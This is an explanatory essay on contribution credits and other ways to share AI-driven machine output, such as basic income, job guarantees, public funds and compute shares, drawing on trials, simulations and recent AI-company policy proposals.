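A state that delays these taxes may have less to tax later. In the simulation, an untaxed AI company used its rent to buy local firms and ended up owning about 69 per cent of the country's capital. The AI levy reduced this to 51 per cent, and the tax on licence fees, with the proceeds paid out to residents, reduced it to 40 per cent. These figures assume the company reinvests all its rent in the country. If it took the rent home as goods instead, it would own none of the capital, but the country would have fewer machines and about 30 per cent less output.

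Countries can back credits more easily if their own residents own the AI, because they can tax those residents' wealth. The public could also own part of the machines. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) notes that companies shift profits and intellectual property abroad to avoid corporate tax, and reviews proposals for public funds that would collect returns as shareholders. Such a fund would back credits more reliably than a tax that companies keep avoiding, but the state would first have to acquire the shares.

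Promising too much is dangerous whatever the source of revenue. In Wossnig's model, governments that paid everyone an income from a 15 per cent income tax ran up debts that grew without limit. An issuer of credits could avoid this by reducing what each credit bought, but holders would bear the loss.

### How could an issuer tell that a person did the work?

In the example, an hour of work that makes 0.025 units earns a credit for 0.25 units, ten times as much, so people would have a strong incentive to cheat. If they used software to claim another 2,000 hours of tutoring or letter-writing, everyone else's credits would lose half their value. The issuer would have to verify that a person did the work and that somebody wanted it.

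It is becoming harder to verify that a person did the work behind a credit. Software can write letters, teach algebra and hold a friendly conversation. When Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid 44 online workers to summarise medical abstracts in 2023, they estimated that between a third and nearly half had used a language model. Physical presence is better evidence for now, although Korinek and Suh discuss a robot priest that performs slightly imperfectly so that nobody notices it is a robot.

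Identity checks can stop somebody from opening a hundred accounts by showing that each account belongs to one real person, but they can't show that the person did the credited work herself. They also shut out honest people. A randomised trial by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied fingerprint checks for food rations in the Indian state of Jharkhand and found that the checks alone did not reduce theft from the scheme. Benefits fell by about 10 per cent among the 23 per cent of recipients who had not previously registered an ID.

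Home carers paid through Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, must record electronically where and when each visit starts and ends. This makes it harder to bill for a visit that never happened, but the record doesn't show whether the carer worked or spent the hour looking at her phone. It also tracks the movements of the disabled person she accompanies.

**Witnesses** can easily verify work done in groups. One supervisor at a soup kitchen, for example, can vouch for twenty volunteers. Private visits are much harder to check. If an inspector earns credits at the same rate as everyone else, spending six minutes checking an hour's visit costs 0.025 units, as much as the visit adds to output in the example. Checking one visit in twenty is affordable, but the penalty must then be severe to deter cheating, and it will sometimes fall on an innocent person. Witnesses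 may also favour their friends, as production team leaders in China did.

Recipient ratings are the most direct evidence that somebody wanted the work, but people tend to rate generously. In a study of Airbnb, Georgios Zervas, Davide Proserpio and John Byers found that nearly 95 per cent of properties had an average rating of 4.5 or 5 stars. A housebound man may be afraid to complain, and a woman with dementia may not remember whether anybody came. Two friends could also certify that they had kept each other company for 20 hours a week, whether or not they had.

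Time banks reduce this last problem by deducting credits from the recipient. If each older person had four hours of credit a week to spend on visits, approving a false one-hour claim would leave them with an hour less of real help. Some would still approve false claims in return for a share of the proceeds, but their credits would limit how many they could approve.

Even an accurate check on claimed hours would make many mistakes on a national scale. Suppose people claim 10,000 hours, of which 500 are false, and the check catches 90 per cent of false claims while wrongly rejecting 2 per cent of genuine ones. It rejects 450 false hours and 190 genuine ones, so about three in ten rejected hours are genuine. To avoid such errors, issuers would probably favour work that is easy to verify, such as helping at a supervised event.

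### What could credit holders do if the issuer cut their credits?

A strike would achieve little. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but that after full automation "we would not be missed". In the example, a strike by everyone who earned credits would reduce output by 50 of 1,000 units. If the state stopped redeeming credits, it would keep the 450 units of machine output it had been handing over, nine times the output lost in the strike.

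Carers who went on strike would still have some leverage, because the people they look after would suffer and their families would complain. But the strike would hurt frail people far more than it hurt the machines' owners. A few specialists, such as the last technicians who can repair a data centre's electricity supply, might keep real power for a time, but they would have little reason to use it on behalf of everyone else.

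Most credit holders would have to rely on votes and the law. Pensioners show that this can work, because elected governments keep paying them even though they have no labour to withhold. The political scientist Paul Pierson found that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut welfare spending much less than they had hoped, partly because so many voters depended on it.

Pensions show how a government can slowly devalue a promise. From 1980 Britain raised its basic state pension in line with prices instead of earnings. The pension still bought as much as before, but over the next three decades it fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. Parliament restored the link with earnings only in 2011. If machines made a country steadily richer, credits that just kept up with prices would give holders a shrinking share of its output.

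*Resolving the automation paradox* cites Norway as an exception among resource-rich countries because it invests its oil revenue in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway was already a democracy with strong unions when it found oil in 1969. This suggests that people should secure a legal claim on machine output while employers still need them. The issuer would have to be unable to rewrite that claim, whereas airlines can rewrite the contracts they offer passengers.

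National elections are also of limited use if the machines' owners are abroad. British voters can elect a government that promises to tax an American AI company, but Wossnig notes that existing digital taxes have angered the United States and that treaties commonly cap taxes on licence fees well below the 30 per cent in the simulation.

### Is there enough work that people want a person to do?

Korinek and Juelfs call work "nostalgic jobs" if people would hire a human to do it even when a machine was cheaper and better. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Restrepo adds hospitality, live performance and entertainment, which people might keep doing because the economy can grow without automating them.

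Some of these preferences may be weaker than they seem. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse the best available treatment for a sick child because a machine provided it. Korinek and Suh similarly argue that if AI became demonstrably fairer than human judges, it would be hard to justify letting a biased human decide people's liberty.

The number of such jobs is also limited. In the mid-2020s, according to rounded labour statistics, the United States had about half a million judges, lawmakers and clergy, 1 million childcare workers, 3 million waiters and bartenders, 3 million registered nurses, 4 million schoolteachers and 4 million home health and personal care aides. Together they were about 15.5 million of roughly 160 million workers, or one in ten. This count is generous because nurses spend much of their time on records and medicines, and many diners would accept a robot waiter.

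Demand could grow as people became richer and had more free time. About 60 million Americans are aged 65 or over. Older people helped by St Gallen's time-credit scheme each received a little over two hours a week. Giving every older American the same amount would take about 4 million full-time workers. Ten hours a week would take about 17 million, though it is doubtful that most older people want that much company from strangers.

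Adding those 17 million to the 15.5 million gives about 33 million full-time jobs, or roughly eight hours a week for each of 160 million people. On these optimistic assumptions, there would be enough human work for most people to have a regular role, but only for about a day a week.

Korinek and Suh show that if society reserved enough jobs for people, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep growing even after machines were able to do everything. In that case, customers would pay ordinary wages and nobody would need credits. If there were far too few such jobs, an issuer of credits would have to invent tasks that hardly anyone wanted, just to justify paying people. Credits would be most useful between these extremes, where people want help from a person but, like many frail pensioners, cannot afford it.

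## How do contribution credits compare with other ways to share machine output?

A government that wanted more company for frail pensioners could pay visitors in credits, hire them for cash, or give everybody money and let pensioners pay for visits themselves. Each option gives people a different claim on what the machines produce, and some claims are much easier to take away than others.

### Five alternatives to credits

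The simplest alternative is a basic income. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country with a few tens of thousands of people, started the first nationwide scheme in 2025, according to *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), 凤凰网's survey of proposals for sharing the gains from AI.

In 1996 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income, a flat cash payment to everyone who makes a recognised contribution. He doubted that voters would support payments to people who did nothing in return. Recognised contributions include paid work, studying, looking for a job, caring for a child or a frail relative, and regular volunteering. People who are too ill or disabled to contribute also qualify. In a 2015 book Atkinson suggested 35 hours a week as a typical requirement. Someone who did 50 hours would receive the same amount as someone who did 35, whereas contribution credits would pay for every hour.

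A job guarantee is a public offer of work, usually at a living wage, to anyone willing and able to do it. A public fund owns shares and pays citizens a dividend from the returns, as Alaska has done with its oil money since 1982. IPPR's *A citizen's income and wealth fund for the UK* quotes two former advisers to Jay Hammond, the governor behind the Alaskan dividend, who recalled that the idea was "neither charity, nor leveling, nor an attempt to build an income floor". Hammond thought Alaskans owned the oil equally and so should share the returns equally.

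OpenAI CEO Sam Altman suggested the newest alternative, "universal basic compute", on a podcast in 2024. Everybody would own a share of the computing power behind a future AI model and could use, resell or donate it, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

| Option | Who pays | Who qualifies | What the recipient holds | Who can change the terms |
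|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxpayers | Every resident | Cash | Lawmakers |
| Participation income | Taxpayers | People who make an approved contribution, or are unable to | Cash | Lawmakers, and officials who approve activities |
| Job guarantee | Taxpayers, minus whatever the work earns | Anyone willing and able to work | A job and a cash wage | Lawmakers and the public employer |
| Public fund | Whoever supplied the fund's assets | Every citizen or resident | A cash dividend | Lawmakers |
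| Compute shares | An AI company, or a state that buys capacity | Everyone | A right to computing power | The supplier, within the law |
| Contribution credits | Mostly the owners of machines, through taxes | People who do recognised work | Units that buy what the issuer offers | The issuer |

Alaska's experience shows that owning something collectively does not guarantee anyone a payment. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. The following year, the state's supreme court ruled that lawmakers had to approve the dividend annually, like any other spending.

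Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank ways to share machine output by how much control they give people over the machines. Under a basic income, people have only their votes. A public fund adds a shareholder's rights, and it can collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. If people hold shares in their own names, they need not rely on the state to pass the dividends on, though they might sell the shares or invest badly. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some machines with an off switch, so that people could still in effect go on strike. They don't discuss contribution credits, which would give holders no more control than a basic income and could also limit where they shopped.

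### When computing power becomes a points economy

If one company supplied the computing power and set the rules for using it, compute shares would be a points economy with the company as issuer. Their value would depend on how the company defined a share. Suppose each person receives 100 units of computing a year, worth $1,000 at $10 each. The company then doubles its capacity and the price falls to $4 a unit. A share defined as 100 units would now be worth $400, while a share defined as a fixed fraction of capacity would have grown to 200 units, worth $800.

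The company could also move its best models to a separate service, or it could charge a fee on resales or ban resales entirely. Most people would need to sell their shares to pay the rent, so a ban would hurt them far more than it would hurt a programmer who used the computing power herself. The risk would be smaller if several companies had to honour the same share and an open market set its price. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks objects that private schemes like this would make people depend on companies, and wants legislation and progressive taxes instead.

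### What the AI companies propose

Anthropic's (2026) framework for American policy, published in June, ties each measure to the unemployment rate. At around 5 per cent, somewhat above the rate in late 2026, it recommends moving towards a capital account for every American, partly funded with shares in AI companies. At around 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people who had used up their benefits or could not find a first job. People who took jobs in fields with shortages, such as child and elder care, would receive more.

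Anthropic lists basic income and a public wealth fund only as candidates for the worst case, in which unemployment passes its historical peaks, and is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for it. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in July that a basic income could become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. The money would come from taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains.

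According to the framework, some measures that suit a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one, because they tie income more closely to employment when society may need to loosen that tie. Contribution credits carry a similar risk, because they would keep income dependent on work even if less and less human work was needed.

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposes a national fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), the fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, and AI companies would supply part of the initial money. The paper also recommends taxing companies' earnings from AI and testing a four-day week at full pay, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

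That month Altman said in an interview that his belief in basic income had weakened and that he now preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities" (quoted in Weeks). His view has changed less than this suggests, because *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) had already proposed taxing companies and land to share out the wealth from AI. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, describes Altman's plan for large companies to hand over 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares. A fund that never sold its shares would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and 40 per cent after twenty.

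According to 凤凰网, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make large AI companies put half of their shares into a public fund at once, and the fund would pay Americans 5 per cent of its value each year.

Both companies have also offered some of their own shares. OpenAI proposed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to a Euronews report republished by Gooya News (2026). That is about $125 per American. Nobody had confirmed a deal. In October Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5 per cent of its shares, subject to shareholders' approval. *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) cites valuations of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for Anthropic, which would make the shares worth $220 to $290 per American. A wholly owned Anthropic subsidiary would hold the shares, so citizens would not own any themselves.

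At these prices, even Sanders's plan, with half of OpenAI and Anthropic together, would pay a dividend of only roughly $170 to $210 per person a year. Share prices already reflect the profits investors expect, so a fund could replace wages only if AI companies earned far more than that or the fund also owned a large part of the rest of the economy.

AI companies benefit from proposals that make them look responsible and might prevent stricter regulation. That is a reason to check who would control the shares, but it does not make shared ownership a bad idea.

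### The case against equal payouts

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, thinks equal payments would waste money that could do more good elsewhere. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, he puts the cost of Andrew Yang's basic income at more than $3 trillion a year. He calculates that for about $1 trillion less, the government could fund or subsidise 20 million jobs serving other people at $75,000 each. It could also pay for childcare allowances, wage bonuses, and wage insurance or training for 50 million people.

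Sperling calls these "double dignity jobs" because they give the worker a decent living and help somebody else live decently. America is short of people to do them. Eight million pupils attend schools without a counsellor, and about 40 per cent of the workers who support people with developmental disabilities leave within a year, largely because of low pay.

The comparison exaggerates the cost of a basic income in today's economy, because taxpayers would get much of the money back. Suppose everyone receives $12,000 and pays half of their earnings in tax. Someone who earns $10,000 pays $5,000 and gains $7,000 overall. Someone who earns $24,000 pays $12,000 and gains nothing. The state could get the same result by sending the first person $7,000 and the second nothing, which economists call a negative income tax. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that used AI agents to assess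 24 policies, recommends a negative income tax as the central policy in a gradual response to automation.

Sperling's objection would become stronger as wages disappeared. If few people had earnings to tax, nearly everyone would gain the full $12,000, and the machines' owners would pay for almost all of it. A government with limited revenue would then have to choose between higher payments and more carers.

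### Do people need to earn their income?

Supporters of credits often argue that people need to earn what they live on. In 2020, OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman backed, began a large American trial of unearned cash. It enrolled 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois and chose 1,000 at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month.

The first results, published in 2024, showed a modest reduction in work. People who received $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market than the comparison group, and they worked about 1.3 hours less a week. They earned about $1,500 a year less, but with the payments they were still almost $10,000 a year better off. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but both effects had disappeared by the second.

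A smaller German trial gave about 120 people who lived alone 1,200 euros a month for three years. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a paper by economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, reports essentially no effect on whether recipients worked. A few moved to part-time hours, which cost the state about 90 euros a month per recipient in lost taxes and contributions. Recipients' mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose all improved considerably, and much of the gain lasted after the payments stopped.

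Kasy, who helped run the German trial, and Lehner think generous and predictable payments gave recipients enough security to change their lives. That can't be the whole explanation, because the American payments were nearly as large and just as regular. The participants also differed, and chance has more influence in a small sample.

The German result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unearned money takes away people's sense of purpose. But most recipients in both trials kept their jobs, and all knew the payments would end, so neither trial shows how people would live if nobody wanted to hire them.

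Evidence on people without jobs comes from Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that includes the village Marie Jahoda studied. From 2020, the regional employment service guaranteed a job there to anyone who had been out of work for at least nine months. The jobs included gardening and carpentry. Kasy and Lehner randomly assigned 62 people to start earlier or later, and compared the municipality with similar places that had no guarantee.

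Almost everyone who received an offer took it. Participants had more structure in their day and more social contact, and they felt more recognised. Long-term unemployment nearly vanished, and people who had recently lost their jobs did not slow their search to wait for the guarantee. Over the programme, each eligible person worked about 555 more days than expected without it, with some of those days in ordinary jobs.

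The job guarantee cost the public about 220 euros a month per participant, after subtracting saved benefits, extra taxes and the enterprise's income. Participants' incomes rose by 153 euros a month. The remaining 67 euros is a low price for the other benefits, if they are as large as they appeared in the trial. But the trial covered only 62 people in one place, and participants gained a job and a higher income together, so the results cannot be used to separate the effects of the two.

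An experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh separated work from pay. Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra randomly divided 745 refugees into three groups. For about two months, one group received paid survey work, another received the same weekly amount without working, and the third received neither. The workers' psychological wellbeing improved substantially more than that of the cash-only group. When asked, 66 per cent of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

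This is the best evidence that work can benefit people apart from the money, but it also weakens the argument that the income has to be earned. If two-thirds of the workers would have done the job for nothing, much of its value to them came from having something to do. A society could meet that need by organising useful activities for people who already had an income. However, the offer to work unpaid was only temporary, and some refugees may have hoped it would lead to another paid job. They also had very few other ways to fill their time, unlike a retired person with friends and hobbies.

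### How credits compare

Contribution credits recruit people to needed work better than a basic income does, but a job guarantee can do the same and pay in cash. The table compares the options at equal funding.

| Option | Security of income | Cost of administration | Who may lose out | Incentive for needed work | Exposure to the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Good while lawmakers maintain it | Low | People with unusually high needs | None | Lawmakers can cut the amount |
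| Participation income | Good for those who qualify | High, because officials must check almost everyone | People whose contribution officials overlook | Weak above the threshold | Officials can also reject a claim |
| Job guarantee | Good for people who can work | High, because the jobs need supervisors | People who cannot work | Strong, if the jobs are useful | The employer controls both job and pay |
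| Public fund | Varies with profits and politics | Low once the fund exists | People with unusually high needs | None | Lawmakers can withhold the dividend |
| Compute shares | Varies with the price of computing | Low, but people need a market to sell in | People who cannot easily use or sell them | None | Very high with a single supplier |
| Contribution credits | Varies with what a credit buys | Very high, because somebody must verify each hour | People who cannot contribute | Strong, if the issuer rewards the right work | Very high, because the issuer sets the rules for earning and spending |

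The cost of checking is a serious weakness even in Atkinson's plan. Suppose a country with a million adults offers each $10,000 a year, and 98 per cent qualify. Refusing the other 20,000 saves $200 million, but checking every adult at $200 a year costs just as much. The policy scholars Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton made this kind of objection in 2007, and added that looser checks would leave little difference between a participation income and a basic income. Credits need closer checks than a participation income, because the issuer has to know how many hours each person worked as well as whether they passed a threshold.

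Payments that depend on work also weaken the worker's bargaining position. Kasy and Lehner point out that people bargain better when they have something to fall back on. A carer with a basic income can walk away from a client who shouts at her. If she lives on credits, leaving could mean she can't pay her rent until she gets another approved client, and the issuer may be slow to find one. A job guarantee protects her more than credits do, because she can leave a bad private employer for a public job, but it does not help if the public employer mistreats her.

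### A cash floor with extra pay for care

A government could combine the two approaches by giving everyone a basic amount in cash and paying extra for care or civic work. Each person's income would be:

income = cash floor + rate per hour × recognised hours

Suppose a community of 100 adults has $120,000 a month to share. Forty of them each do 50 hours of recognised work a month, or 2,000 hours altogether.

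| Design | Income without recognised work | Income with 50 hours | Gain from falsely claiming 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments only | $1,200 | $1,200 | None |
| $1,000 floor, $10 an hour | $1,000 | $1,500 | $100 |
| $800 floor, $20 an hour | $800 | $1,800 | $200 |
| Credits only, worth $60 an hour | Nothing | $3,000 | About $600 |

With a floor of $1,000, a false claim pays only a sixth of what it would under credits alone, so the community can check less. An official who wrongly rejects all of someone's hours takes away a third of her income instead of all of it. Somebody who is ill, or whose contribution nobody recognises, still has $1,000.

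The difficulty is deciding how high to set the floor. If $10 an hour attracts too few carers, doubling it takes $200 a month from everyone's floor, including that of people who cannot work. If the floor is too high, there may not be enough money left to recruit anyone. In Yamada's simulation, essential work collapsed once a free income covered enough of people's needs, although the German recipients kept working while receiving 1,200 euros a month. A government could start with a low floor and raise it for as long as enough people still took the necessary jobs.

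Several current proposals come close to this design. Kasy and Lehner propose a basic income for everybody and guaranteed jobs for people who need the structure and recognition of work, particularly the long-term unemployed. Anthropic proposes higher payments for people who take up care work, though only people without other work would qualify for the basic amount.

Sperling opposes an unconditional cash floor but wants to recognise more kinds of contribution. He finds it odd that looking after a neighbour's disabled child counts as a job but looking after one's own does not. He would consider paying family carers in some cases, with clear standards for the work and safeguards against fraud. If carers also had a cash floor, the standards could be looser, because less money would depend on them.

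### Why pay in credits instead of cash?

The strongest argument for credits is that the same money does more good. If the state pays a healthy man an extra $10 to spend an hour with a lonely widow, it helps both of them instead of only him, and the refugee experiment suggests that he may gain more from the visit than from the money alone. Voters may also be more willing to fund credits than unconditional payments. Sperling cites a finding that when Americans were asked to imagine a world in which machines do almost all paid work, they preferred by two to one that support depend on some effort or contribution.

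This is a good argument for paying people to visit widows, but the state could pay the man an ordinary wage of $10, which he could spend wherever he liked. Credits need some further advantage to justify their restrictions.

Contribution credits have an advantage over cash when the issuer can offer things that cost it almost nothing, such as empty cinema seats. They may also have one when cash would discourage people from helping, as with the Italian blood donors who objected to cash but not to vouchers. Both advantages are limited to small rewards, because flats and groceries are expensive to provide and a credit that paid the rent would probably feel much like a wage to the person earning it.

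Trammell and Ho give three reasons for a state to provide something directly instead of handing out cash: people may choose badly, their choices may affect others, or the state may be able to supply it more cheaply in bulk. The second is a reason to pay for visits to the widow, who benefits from how the man spends his afternoon, but not to control where he shops. The third might apply to housing, if the state could build flats for much less than private developers. But the state could still let those flats for cash, and tenants who disliked them could take their money to another landlord.
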